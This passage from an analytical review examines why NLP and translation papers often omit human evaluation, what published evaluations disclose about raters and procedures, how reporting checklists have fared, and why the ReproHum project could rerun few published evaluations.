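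The program's error marks can also bias ratings towards related systems. A translation system built on GPT-4 came first both in the assisted ranking and in a ranking based on GPT-4's error marks alone. Zouhar and colleagues also advise against using assisted ratings to test automatic metrics, because the ratings are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks. This trial, too, covered only English–German translation.

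### Access to raters

Funding does not help if no suitable raters are available. Half of the respondents to Zhou and colleagues' survey ranked expert raters among their three most limiting resources, so lack of access to raters is the best-supported cause in practitioners' own accounts. Zouhar and Kocmi also blame a shortage of multilingual raters, but they offer no data on it.

Human evaluation for a single paper is easier than the size of the largest campaigns can suggest. According to Zouhar and Kocmi, the WMT 2025 evaluation used 158 raters over two months, but WMT compares many systems across many language pairs. The 28-hour example above needs three people for a little over nine hours each. The difficulty is finding three who know both languages well.

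Human evaluation is hard for some "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text for training systems and often few speakers whom researchers can reach. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (Catalan, 2025) describes a team at WMT 2024 that built systems for Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese. None of its members spoke these languages, so they could not confirm that the translations were correct.

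Zouhar and Kocmi's list of 2025 papers does not suggest that rare languages account for most of the missing human evaluations. Of the 81 listed papers that needed a human evaluation, six have "low-resource" or "low-resourced" in the title. Four of those six had people judge the output, compared with 22 of the other 75, though six papers are too few for a firm conclusion. Teams that choose to work on such a language may already include speakers or know some. Many of the papers without human judges dealt with widely spoken languages.

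The access explanation fits sign languages better. The list contains five sign language translation papers that needed a human evaluation, and none had one.

The need for specialist knowledge also limits human evaluation in text generation. *SPHERE* (2025), which proposes a way to document evaluations of interactive systems, reviews 13 NLP papers with user evaluations. Only three used experts in the relevant field. The others used students or crowd workers, or did not describe their users. Experts may have been unavailable, or the researchers may have chosen people who were cheaper and easier to recruit.

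Remedies for poor access to raters have been tested less than remedies for cost. ESA widens the pool of raters because they do not need training in MQM's error categories, but they still have to know both languages. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on English–German, for which translators are plentiful.

*SPHERE* recommends working with organisations that already have contact with the people a study needs. It gives the example of a team that built a training system for mental health counsellors and recruited participants through 7 Cups of Tea, an online support service. This is only one success, and many languages and fields have no such organisation.

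Catalan proposes a platform for recruiting raters. Raters would list their languages and say what they want in return, which could include money or co-authorship. They would also earn badges for completing tasks, with the most valuable badges going to those who worked on the least-served languages. The paper presents a design with sketches of the screens, but nobody has yet shown that such a site would attract raters.

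### Set-up effort

Zouhar and Kocmi give most weight to this cause. They asked five NLP researchers to set up the same small evaluation in five tools, in random order. None of the researchers had particular experience with the tools. Each one installed the software, loaded two English sentences with two German translations of each, rated the translations and retrieved the results. A researcher who spent more than ten minutes on one step could ask for help.

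The tools were Pearmut, Appraise (long used by WMT), Factgenie (for marking passages in generated text), and the general annotation tools Potato and Label Studio. Afterwards the researchers rated each tool from 0 to 10.

| Tool | Mean time of those who finished | Gave up | Ease of use | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearmut | 11 min | 0 of 5 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Label Studio | 19 min | 0 of 5 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
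| Factgenie | 20 min | 1 of 5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Potato | 23 min | 2 of 5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Appraise | 25 min | 2 of 5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The mean times omit the people who gave up, which makes the harder tools look easier than they were. One researcher abandoned three of the five tools: Potato after 26 minutes, Appraise after 42 and Factgenie after 69. Another left Potato after 8 minutes, and a third left Appraise after 26. Including the time they spent raises the mean to about 29 minutes for Appraise and 30 for Factgenie, and lowers it slightly for Potato.

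Zouhar and Kocmi also gave the task to an AI coding agent, which wrote working set-up scripts for Pearmut and Label Studio but failed with the other three tools. As coding agents improve, set-up effort should matter less, whichever tool a team chooses.

Pearmut's developers ran this trial, chose the task and asked how well each tool suited translation evaluation, which they built Pearmut for. The exact means are unreliable because there were only five participants. The failures are harder to dismiss, because two of the researchers could not get WMT's established tool to work even for a toy example.

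Zouhar and Kocmi also did not ask the researchers in their comparison to try a spreadsheet, the most obvious alternative, although their table of features describes spreadsheets as easy to set up on a small scale. The students in *Flaw or Artifact?* worked from a link to Google Sheets, and Mei and colleagues recorded their own judgments of papers there. A spreadsheet cannot easily hide the rest of the task from a rater or balance assignments, but it avoids most of the installation problem for a small study.

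#### Minutes of set-up beside hours of rating

The measured set-up times are short compared with the rating time. Twenty-five minutes is 1.5% of 28 hours, and the 69 minutes that one researcher spent on Factgenie is about 4%. A team that can arrange 28 hours of rating is unlikely to abandon the plan over a 14-minute difference between tools.

Set-up could still discourage human evaluation because it takes the researchers' own time, often just before a deadline, while other people do the rating. It also adds proportionally more work to small evaluations. Comparing two systems on 50 segments takes about 70 minutes of rating at the speed measured above. An hour spent setting up software nearly doubles the work, and the researcher may well look through a few outputs informally instead.

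The trial also left out most of the work of a real campaign, including writing detailed guidelines, obtaining ethics approval, recruiting and training raters, arranging payment and putting the tool online. These tasks may take days, and a better interface would shorten few of them.

There is little evidence from practitioners that set-up is a leading cause. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, engineering resources were among the least common top-three choices, even though the option explicitly mentioned a lack of engineers and time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for a related task, analysing a system's errors. Schmidtová and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers liked the idea of error analysis but named page limits and a lack of tools, resources, time or money as barriers.

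#### What Pearmut changes

Pearmut installs with one command and includes DA, MQM and ESA, along with attention checks, tutorials and a statistical test. A team that accepts the defaults gets a recognised protocol without designing one.

To test whether Pearmut also works for raters, ten bilingual speakers judged 540 translations from English into seven languages, switching between Pearmut and Appraise after every three documents. They took 124 (±19) seconds per screen in Pearmut and 145 (±24) in Appraise. These ranges overlap, and Zouhar and Kocmi describe the speeds as similar. The raters clearly preferred Pearmut, giving it 8.3 out of 10 for both speed and clarity, compared with 6.3 and 6.0 for Appraise.

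WMT adopted Pearmut for its 2026 evaluation, which shows that the tool can handle a large campaign. But WMT has always used human judges. The trials do not show whether an easier tool leads authors to add a human evaluation they would otherwise have skipped. To find out, someone would have to count papers again after the tool has spread, or offer it to some teams and not others.

### Automatic metrics and LLM judges

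Authors may also leave out human evaluation because they consider automatic metrics an adequate substitute and see little reason to pay for ratings. Zouhar and Kocmi suspect that translation researchers trust automatic metrics too much. The survey by Zhou and colleagues gives this some support. In it, 50% of respondents agreed that standard automatic metrics were a reliable way to assess their systems, and only slightly more (56%) said the same of crowd workers' ratings. One respondent called automatic metrics "more scalable and objective than human evaluation".

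Researchers also use automatic metrics to decide which systems to show to human judges. Among respondents who used crowd workers, 47% said they always or often did so only if a system had first scored well on automatic metrics. A system that people would have liked may therefore never get a human evaluation if its BLEU score is low.

Human evaluation was already rare in translation papers of the 2010s, which usually used BLEU instead. LLM judges came later, so they cannot explain why it was rare then.

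Some authors now give cost as their reason for using an LLM judge. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) describes the method as a way to reduce the expense of human evaluators. In the same passage, it cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 and human raters agreed on dialogue quality only 66% of the time, and acknowledges that nobody had confirmed that the newer models it used did better.

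*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites two estimates of how much human evaluation work models can save. In a study of clinical documents, LLM judges cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts. In software engineering, models could take over 9% to 33% of the manual work without significantly changing inter-rater agreement, provided that people handled the cases in which the model was unsure. The first estimate measures speed and the second measures the share of work handed over, which may be modest even though models are much faster than people.

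#### How far LLM judges have replaced people

Mei and colleagues provide the best data on this, although their sample does not show the most important cases. About half of the 284 papers they read by hand used an LLM judge, and 20% of those used it for quality criteria that no person had assessed. A model therefore partly replaced human raters in roughly 28 papers, or about a tenth of the sample.

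Mei and colleagues read only papers that included some human evaluation, so their sample of 284 excludes any paper that relied entirely on an LLM judge. The 20% therefore measures only partial replacement, and complete replacement could be much more common.

Mei and colleagues also estimate how often papers had both people and an LLM judge assess the same criteria, which would let authors check one against the other. At EMNLP the share was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The share rose over the whole period, as they report, but fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025.

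It is unclear whether that fall reflects a real change. Authors may have become confident enough in LLM judges to stop checking them, which would fit with the drop in human evaluation in the same year. But the figures may just be noisy. A language model labelled these papers, and Mei and colleagues accepted its labels for any question on which it matched human readers more than 75% of the time. With agreement near 75%, labelling errors could easily produce a fall of this size.

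*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) traces the spread of LLM judges to studies in which the judges' scores correlated with human ratings on common test sets. Those ratings came from studies that used different definitions and scales, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the judge measures what its users want.

For simple criteria, a new human check need not cost much. *Flaw or Artifact?* paid its three students $225 in total and found strong agreement between their majority verdicts and its LLM judge. That result applies only to judging whether an answer matches a known solution. Judging the quality of a story or a medical summary would take more time and probably require raters with more expertise.

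### Reviewers and research habits

Authors have less reason to pay for human evaluation if reviewers accept papers without it, and reviewers often do. The 55 translation papers from 2025 that lacked a needed human evaluation had all passed peer review at leading conferences, and some acknowledged the omission in their limitations sections. Without data on rejected papers, though, these cases don't show whether a human evaluation improves a paper's chances of acceptance.

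Practitioners' accounts suggest that habit matters a great deal. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 55% of respondents put existing standards and practices among the top three influences on their evaluations, including 67% of academics and 43% of others. Reporting results in a paper was a goal for 77% of all respondents and 90% of academics. One interviewee, explaining why generation papers rarely test for bias, said that reviewers cared only about the number of benchmarks a model had run on. The same pressure would favour any cheap automatic score over a slow human one.

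Differences between tasks also suggest that habit plays a part. Yang and colleagues found almost the same shortfall in human evaluation in question answering as in translation. A shortage of bilingual raters could explain the shortfall in translation, but most question answering papers do not need such raters. Researchers have long scored outputs in both tasks automatically against reference answers. An established metric is not enough by itself to displace human judges, though, because summarization also has a standard word-overlap metric and shows no such shortfall.

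Zhou and colleagues recommend that conferences change what they reward, for example by favouring work on systems in real use and methods from fields with more experience of studying people. They did not test this, but a conference could do so fairly easily by asking authors to include a human evaluation or explain its absence, and then comparing its papers with those of earlier years. The explanations would also be the first direct evidence from authors about why they leave human evaluation out.

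## What papers disclose about their human evaluations

Most papers that report a human evaluation omit details that another team would need to repeat it. In June 2026, two research groups published large audits of what papers report about their raters, instructions and procedures. Both found that papers usually give the number of items, but that fewer than half report how much the raters agreed. The audits' findings on some other details seem to conflict, mainly because the groups defined those details differently.

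### Twenty details in 284 papers

Mei and colleagues read 284 papers on long-form generation from 2024 and 2025 and answered 37 questions about each. Twenty were about whether the paper reports a particular detail. If a paper contained several human evaluations, the team looked only at the first. They gave credit for any information, so a paper that mentioned only its raters' degrees counted as describing their background.

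| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Quality criteria | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any background information on the raters | 71% |
| Reasons for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Instructions for raters | 52% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Rating interface (code or image) | 28% |
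| Earlier work cited for the criteria | 26% |
| Steps to ensure quality, such as training | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of items used to calculate agreement | 17% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Filtering of ratings | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

None of the papers chose its sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

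The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, and only five papers reported more than 13. Mei and colleagues expect most papers to report 15 or 16. They do not expect any paper to report all 20, because some details will not apply. For example, agreement figures may be unnecessary if the raters settle every disagreement by discussion.

A paper that reported only the seven most common details would give the criteria, the reasons for choosing them, the instructions, the number of items, the number of raters, some information about who the raters were, and how much they agreed. Another team trying to repeat the evaluation would still have to guess what the raters saw on screen, how the authors recruited them, whether the authors discarded any ratings, and how the authors handled disagreements.

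The count of seven is only a rough guide to whether anyone could repeat the evaluation. Some of the missing details, such as ethics review, would hardly affect a rerun. The list of 20 also leaves out details that matter for a rerun, such as whether the judged outputs are available and how many people judged each item, although Mei and colleagues did record the latter.

The details can also be hard to find. A fifth of the papers put them only in an appendix, and nearly half split them between the appendix and the main text.

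Reporting was no better in papers that used human judgments to check an LLM judge, as far as Mei and colleagues could see.

### Eight years of annotation tasks

Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a longer period and more kinds of work. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 at ACL conferences and in an associated journal for 34 terms, such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. A task means one set of instructions applied to one set of data, so a paper can contain several. About half the tasks evaluate model output, and most of the others build datasets.

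To test the model, 12 researchers and students coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand. At least two people read each paper and settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reader.

They started with 61 papers and dropped 20. In some, the readers still disagreed on the number of tasks after a third person had looked. In others, at least two readers thought there were more than three tasks and found the structure too complex. The test therefore excludes the most confusing papers, on which the model may do worse.

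Across all eight years, papers gave some information on who the raters were, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues call recruitment, for 90.4% of tasks, and the number of items for 86.0%. They provided usable guidelines for only 34.1% of tasks, gave information on the raters' language proficiency for 24.0%, and mentioned training for 18.7%.

They also report that 86.5% of tasks state the raters' expertise, but this is misleading because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model labelled as needing no special expertise, a label it could assign even if the paper said nothing about the raters. Without those tasks, the figure is 47%.

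#### Evaluations compared with datasets

Papers describe the people who evaluate a model less fully than the people who build a dataset, and this gap lasted throughout the period. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a regression to predict whether a paper mentions at least one of four quality measures: training, filtering, an agreement figure, or a way of settling disagreements. Papers that built a dataset were significantly more likely to mention one, while the year of publication made little difference.

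Part of this gap may arise because a dataset usually needs one final label for each item, so its builders have to settle disagreements. Evaluators can average the scores instead, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not count as settling disagreements. But the researchers found the same gap in whether papers reported who the raters were and whether they were paid. Those details apply equally to both kinds of work, so evaluators do seem to report less.

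### Why the two audits seem to clash

The table below compares the two audits. The first column shows figures from Mei and colleagues, and the second shows figures from the later half of Kunilovskaya and colleagues' data, which is closer in time to the first audit.

| Detail | Papers, 2024–2025 | Annotation tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 85% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% | 68% |
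| Inter-rater agreement | 46% | 42% |
| Guidelines | 52% | 40% |
| Pay | 29% | 63% |
| Recruitment | 35% | 92% |

The largest difference is in recruitment. Mei and colleagues asked which platform the raters came from, such as the online work sites Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues asked what kind of people the raters were. For example, "Three graduate students rated the summaries" describes the raters but doesn't name a platform.

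In 53% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025, the raters were a specific group such as students, experts or colleagues, and in another 11% they were the papers' own authors. Crowd workers did the rating in 25% of tasks, and mixed groups in 3%. If only tasks with crowd workers or mixed groups had named a platform, about 28% of tasks would have named one, which is close to the 35% that Mei and colleagues found.

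The difference in pay disclosure has a similar cause. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also counted statements that raters worked for free, and they treated authors who rated outputs themselves as unpaid. Unpaid work accounts for 15 of the 63 percentage points. For 48% of tasks, the paper said that raters were paid, and for 32% it gave an amount.

That still leaves 48% against 29%. The samples may explain the rest, since one audit includes dataset papers, which mention pay more often, and the other does not. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also selected papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers may describe it more carefully. When the team compared its sample with a random one, the significant differences in frequency averaged about 5 points and reached 18. They went in both directions, so the selection did not raise every figure.

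Mei and colleagues counted a paper as reporting its guidelines if it described the instructions at all. Kunilovskaya and colleagues required enough material, in the paper or through a link or citation, for someone else to repeat the work. Their stricter definition produced the lower figure, 40%, which is therefore the better estimate of how often a second team could give its raters the same instructions.

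The definitions do not clearly explain the gap in the number of raters. The gap may exist because many papers say three people judged each item without saying whether the same three judged all of them. Only a lenient reader could accept that as the number of raters.

### How reliable the audits are

Mei and colleagues' audit also relied on human raters, who often disagreed. The team measured agreement on only five papers, comparing three student readers' answers with the joint answers of the two lead authors. Agreement was 81% on yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51), 69% on multiple-choice questions that allowed one answer, and 53% on those that allowed several.

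If readers are as likely to miss a detail that is there as to see one that isn't, their mistakes make rare details look more common than they are. Suppose 28 of the 284 papers mention an ethics review and readers misjudge one paper in ten. They would miss about three of the 28 but wrongly credit about 26 of the other 256. The audit would then report 51 papers, or 18%, when the true share is 10%. Readers may be more likely to overlook a detail than to imagine one, which would shrink or reverse the bias.

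Sampling error is also larger than the appendix suggests. The appendix gives standard errors of at most 0.0013, or about a tenth of a percentage point, but with 284 papers, a share near 50% should have a standard error of about 3 points, which gives a margin of about 6 points either way. The printed values are too small by a factor of about 22, which is the square root of 500. Mei and colleagues redrew their sample 500 times to estimate the error, and they seem to have divided by that square root by mistake. The caption of their main chart gives the right range, 1 to 3 points.

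Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested agreement on more material. Two people coding the same task gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.585. The model matched the final human answers 79.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.606. That comparison slightly favours the model, because the final answers came after discussion. The model matched the answers people gave before discussion 74.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.602.

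Agreement varied a great deal between questions.

| Question | Two people agreed | Model matched the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether raters were paid | 85% | 81% |
| Whether raters had training | 83% | 88% |
| Who the raters were | 66% | 59% |
| Whether guidelines were usable | 66% | 72% |
| Level of expertise | 52% | 53% |
| Number of items | 49% | 58% |

The 34% figure for usable guidelines is the most doubtful of the headline results, because the model was wrong about guidelines in 28% of the test tasks. If all of its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 6% or as high as 62%. Most likely the errors partly cancel out.

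The figure for recruitment is more reliable than the 59% suggests, because that question had five possible answers and confusing "mixed" with "crowd workers" does not change whether a paper reported recruitment at all.

The last row of the table shows that papers gave a number of items for about 86% of tasks, but two people with research experience agreed on that number only half the time. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, but the papers themselves also seem to be at fault, because they often give several totals, such as the size of the whole dataset and the size of the part that people judged. A detail can therefore be reported and still be of little use to a second team.

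The published tables also contain at least one processing error. They list agreement figures as reported for more than 99% of tasks, although about 60% of tasks had no measure of agreement.

#### What silence means

An audit of papers covers only what authors reported, so it can miss steps they took, such as careful rater training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore treat a missing detail as a gap in transparency and do not assume the step was skipped.

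Mei and colleagues found that only 6% of papers mention filtering and 22% mention other quality-control steps. These figures show that authors rarely report quality control, but not that it "is rarely employed," as Mei and colleagues conclude. The absence of power analyses is stronger evidence that authors didn't do them, since anyone who had done one would have had a good reason to mention it as justification for their sample size.

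A paper may also report a step that was done poorly. If a paper said that two friends of its authors rated ten outputs each, unpaid and untrained, and often disagreed, it would score well in either audit. A careful study by professional translators would score badly if its authors described it in two lines. Only the authors can supply the missing details, and teams trying to rerun evaluations have had to ask for them.

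### Home-made protocols

Even a full description does not make results comparable if every team uses a different protocol. Zouhar and Kocmi briefly label the protocol in each of the 26 translation papers from 2025 that had a human evaluation. Grouped by type, the labels look like this:

| Protocol | Papers |
|---|---|
| DA, MQM or ESA, sometimes with another method | 9 |
| Choosing between outputs, and nothing else | 4 |
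| The authors' own rating scales | 6 |
| Other judgments or analyses | 7 |

About a third of the papers used at least one of the three established protocols. Seven used DA, three used MQM and one used ESA, including two papers that used two protocols each. The ad-hoc scales run from 1 to 4, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

This supports the claim that translation papers often use non-standard protocols, but many had a good reason, because Direct Assessment (DA) would not have measured what they were evaluating. One paper on animated songs tested whether the translated lyrics could be sung, another on healthcare assessed clinical risk, and a third measured whether people would share a translation.

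Only three of the 26 papers used home-made scales purely for general qualities such as fluency and adequacy. They are the clearest cases where a standard protocol would have taken little extra work and made the results easier to compare. The case is less clear for the four papers that only had raters choose between outputs. That method is well established and suits a comparison of two systems, but it gives no score that a later paper could use.

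The list is weaker evidence that the protocols are poorly documented, because Zouhar and Kocmi label all 26 and do not record which papers explained their instructions or scales. The two audits are better evidence of poor documentation, although neither focuses on translation.

#### Names for quality criteria

In text generation, even the names of the criteria are inconsistent. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) reviewed 23 papers from 2020 on generating poems, stories, jokes and similar texts. Several papers tried to measure whether the output was new, but they called this "novelty", "originality", "surprise" or "unpredictability". Two measured the opposite, "typicality". Papers that evaluated whether the text made sense called this "coherence", "semantics" or "meaning".

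A reader cannot tell whether two of these names refer to the same thing unless the papers define them. A story can be surprising without being original, for example if it copies the twist of a little-known novel.

According to Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's table, 15 of the 23 papers also gave no reason for their choice of criteria, seven gave one, and one had no questions for raters. Two of the seven justified their criteria by citing an earlier study of computer-written poetry, but that study had not explained its choice either.

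Conversely, papers use one name for different qualities. Celikyilmaz and colleagues include spelling in their definition of "fluency", whereas the translation scale from the 1990s partly measured how native the English sounded. A well-phrased sentence with two typing errors could score badly under the first definition and well under the second. Howcroft and colleagues called for standard definitions in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020). Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) cite that paper in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* as evidence of inconsistent criteria and reporting.

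Mei and colleagues found that evaluation criteria still vary widely between recent papers on the same task, and that only about a quarter of papers cite earlier work to justify their criteria. Some variation makes sense, since coherence matters more in a story than in a short answer. But when researchers choose and name their own criteria for each paper, readers cannot easily combine the results.

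### Datasheets, cards and checklists

General advice seems to have had a limited effect. In 2019, van der Lee and colleagues published recommendations for human evaluation that included ways to handle order effects. These arise when raters improve with practice, get tired or let one item influence how they judge the next. The simplest remedy is to show items in a random order.

*Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (Bojic, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 173 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found that only 14% described any measure against such biases. Of these papers, 83% gave the number of raters, 34% reported agreement between them and 16% used a statistical test. Some researchers had probably finished their studies before the advice appeared, and others may have randomised the order without saying so.

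Forms with specific questions for authors are a more direct remedy. Researchers have proposed several, but there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

#### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 of the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) in 2025. Each experiment gets its own sheet, which would help readers tell how many annotation tasks a paper contains. Kunilovskaya and colleagues dropped papers where this was unclear.

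Neither of the 2026 audits recorded whether a paper came with a datasheet, so they cannot show how many authors use datasheets or whether papers with them are easier to repeat. A fair test would be to give the same evaluation to several outside teams, some with a completed datasheet and some with only the paper, and compare how many details each team had to guess.

#### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and proposes a short summary card for evaluations of general-purpose AI models. The card lists the types of input and output, the languages tested, and each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. It also has space for safety results and outside risk assessments.

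They filled in the card for three models from public documents and had to leave many fields empty. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, for example, they could not determine the metric or the prompting method used for any of the listed scores.

In its present form, the card would do little for human evaluation. The paper says that repeating a human evaluation requires clear criteria and instructions, but the card has no fields for raters, instructions or agreement, so authors could add these details only in the footnotes. The designers acknowledge that they have yet to test whether the card is useful.

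#### The ACL checklist

The Responsible NLP Checklist, first used in 2022, has a much wider reach because authors who submit papers to ACL conferences have to complete it. In their 2026 review of evaluation methods, Dhar and colleagues compared the checklist with 22 problems that researchers have raised since 1981 and found that it at least partly addresses eight.

Human evaluation counts as one of the eight because the checklist includes questions about raters' instructions and pay. Choosing a sample size, which would call for a power analysis, is part of a problem the checklist does not address. None of the 284 papers includes a power analysis, which is consistent with this omission but does not prove that a question about power analyses would have changed anything.

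Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved after the checklist was introduced. They scored each annotation task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. Which details apply depends on the task, so a study with a single rater loses no points for omitting inter-rater agreement.

They then used a method called interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. They fitted the equation

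score = a + bt + cP + dtP,

where P is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. If t counts the years from 2022, then b is the yearly growth before the checklist, c is the jump in 2022, and d is the change in yearly growth after it. For example, if scores had risen by 3 points a year before 2022 and by 1 point a year afterwards, d would be −2 points.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. They stepped up slightly in 2022, but there was no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Scores kept rising after that, more slowly than before. Mei and colleagues' data are consistent with this slower rise, since reporting rates were similar from 2023 to 2025 for the details that their model could identify reliably.

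The shift towards evaluations of model output cannot fully explain the slower growth. These evaluations became much more common after 2022, and papers describe them less fully. But when Kunilovskaya and colleagues plotted the two kinds of work separately, they found that growth had slowed in both at about the same time.

None of this shows that the checklist failed, because there is no comparison group of similar conferences without one and the earlier trend rests on only four years. For some kinds of study, reporting rose sharply around 2021, which makes the projected trend steeper and later growth look slower by comparison. Checklists may have contributed to that rise, since in 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced the one on which the ACL version is based.

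EMNLP papers already had fairly high scores in 2018. ACL and especially NAACL papers started much lower but caught up, and after 2022 the three conferences were at a similar level. The checklist may have helped keep them there, but much of the catching up happened before it existed.

An average score can also hide changes in individual details, and these were large.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
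|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| Pay, including unpaid work | 37% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Number of items | 88% | 85% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% |

Reporting of instructions and pay, the two details that Dhar and colleagues link to the checklist, improved the most in this table, as one would expect if the checklist worked. But reporting of the total number of raters, which neither checklist request covers, also rose, by 19 points, and comparing two four-year averages cannot show when a change began. The checklist may have contributed, but the size of its effect is unknown.

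Another weakness of such checklists is that authors complete them themselves and reviewers rarely verify the answers, as Mei and colleagues point out. An author can tick "yes" for instructions even if the paper includes only one vague sentence about them. Conferences could easily check how accurate the answers are by comparing a random sample of completed checklists with the papers.

### The cost of reporting more

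Documenting an evaluation takes time, and not every evaluation deserves the same amount. Mei and colleagues accept that a team testing new versions of a model every few days may reasonably put speed first, but they ask such teams to disclose what they have left out.

They argue that published papers can fit the essentials into a short paragraph, and they give an example of about 160 words, which few papers would lack room for. The example describes their own audit, covering the questions, the papers, the five readers and their training, the level of agreement and the analysis, and refers to an appendix for the instructions and screenshots.

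The example also contains a mistake. It gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 on multiple-choice questions, while the methods section gives 81% and 0.46 to 0.52. Readers could not spot the conflict without the longer account. The paragraph is quick to write, but it works best alongside a datasheet or appendix with the full record.

A second objection is that a fixed list of requirements could push every study into the same design. Mei and colleagues agree that studies with different aims should use different designs. They recommend that authors first look at earlier protocols and explain why they adopt or reject them. The paper on animated songs could then explain in one sentence why it measured singability, and a paper with its own 1 to 4 fluency scale would have to explain what was wrong with existing scales.

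Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect papers to report raters' age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation only when the task involves subjective or social judgments, such as identifying hate speech. A rater's politics could affect whether they find a joke sexist, but would hardly affect their view of a weather report's grammar. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that demands for more information should not lead researchers to collect sensitive data they do not need.

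## What happened when researchers tried to rerun published evaluations

ReproHum, the largest project to rerun published human evaluations, found that outsiders could repeat only a small share of them, even with the original authors' help. Anya Belz and Ehud Reiter led the project, which involved more than 20 laboratories and studied which features of an evaluation make its results reproducible. Under the original plan, two laboratories would each rerun the same published experiment, and later rounds would vary the number of raters or the difficulty of the task.

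The organisers first had to find suitable experiments. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the search and explain why they changed the plan. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments*, Belz and colleagues also check randomly drawn papers.

### From 177 papers to six experiments

In July 2022 the organisers searched papers from the ACL main conference and the journal *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL), published from 2018 to 2022, for both "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177 matches. They dropped 61 of these: the 15 already mentioned as too expensive or impractical to rerun, and 46 that had no new human evaluation of system outputs.

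Public information was rarely enough to rerun the experiments in the other 116 papers, so the organisers emailed the authors. They asked for the outputs raters had judged, the form raters had filled in, the number and type of raters, and the total cost. Authors who did not answer got up to two reminders, the second from a professor.

| Stage | Papers | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 | |
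| Suitable after screening | 116 | |
| An author replied | 45 | |
| The author sent enough to continue | 20 | 28 |
| Every recorded property was clear | 15 | 20 |
| The organisers chose to rerun it | 5 | 6 |

Even the 20 helpful authors seldom answered everything at once. The organisers asked further questions about 26 of the 28 experiments, usually over several rounds, and never got all the answers for eight experiments.

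They also wanted the experiments balanced across three features: the number of raters (two levels), the difficulty of the judgments (three levels) and the raters' training or expertise (three levels). That makes 18 combinations, far too many for 20 experiments to cover evenly, so they settled for six.

### Where 5%, 13%, 17% and "about 20%" come from

The two papers give four different percentages for the share of evaluations that outsiders could repeat.

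| Published figure | Count behind it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fewer than 5% of 116 papers; 1 of 20 in the random check | Public information was enough |
| 13% | 15 of 116 papers | Every property was clear after the author's help |
| 17% | 20 of 115 papers | The author sent enough to continue |
| About 20% | None given | Repeatable with the author's help |

The count of 115 leaves out one paper whose author did send enough information. The organisers dropped it because its experiment, on changes in language use over time, was too different from the rest.

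The 17% is easy to misread because the number 20 appears twice in the selection process. *Non-Repeatable Experiments* gives the figure after mentioning the 20 experiments with no unclear properties, but those came from only 15 papers. The 17% matches the 20 papers whose authors sent enough information to continue, five of which still had gaps. "About 20%" looks like the same 17% rounded up.

So 13% is the best estimate of how often a determined outsider could get the full details. It falls to 11% (15 of 131) if the base includes the 15 papers the organisers ruled out as too expensive or impractical.

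The 13%, 17% and "about 20%" all count an unanswered email as a failure. Among the 45 papers whose authors replied, 15 (33%) ended up with every property clear. If the authors who didn't reply had kept equally good records, about a third of the evaluations would be repeatable in principle. But a second team can only work with the information it receives, so 13% is more useful for judging how many evaluations could be rerun.

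### Which details go missing

For the random check, Belz and colleagues drew 20 papers from a pool of 631 ACL, TACL and EMNLP papers that met the same criteria. This time they did not contact the authors and used only the papers, their supplements and linked materials. One paper provided both the judged outputs and the rating form, and three provided only one of the two.

The table below shows how often they could determine selected properties of the 26 experiments in these papers. The last column gives the same counts for the 28 experiments whose authors had helped.

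| Property | Public information only (of 26) | With authors' help (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 26 | 28 |
| Quality criterion | 26 | 28 |
| Total number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Raters per item | 19 | 28 |
| Type of rater | 14 | 26 |
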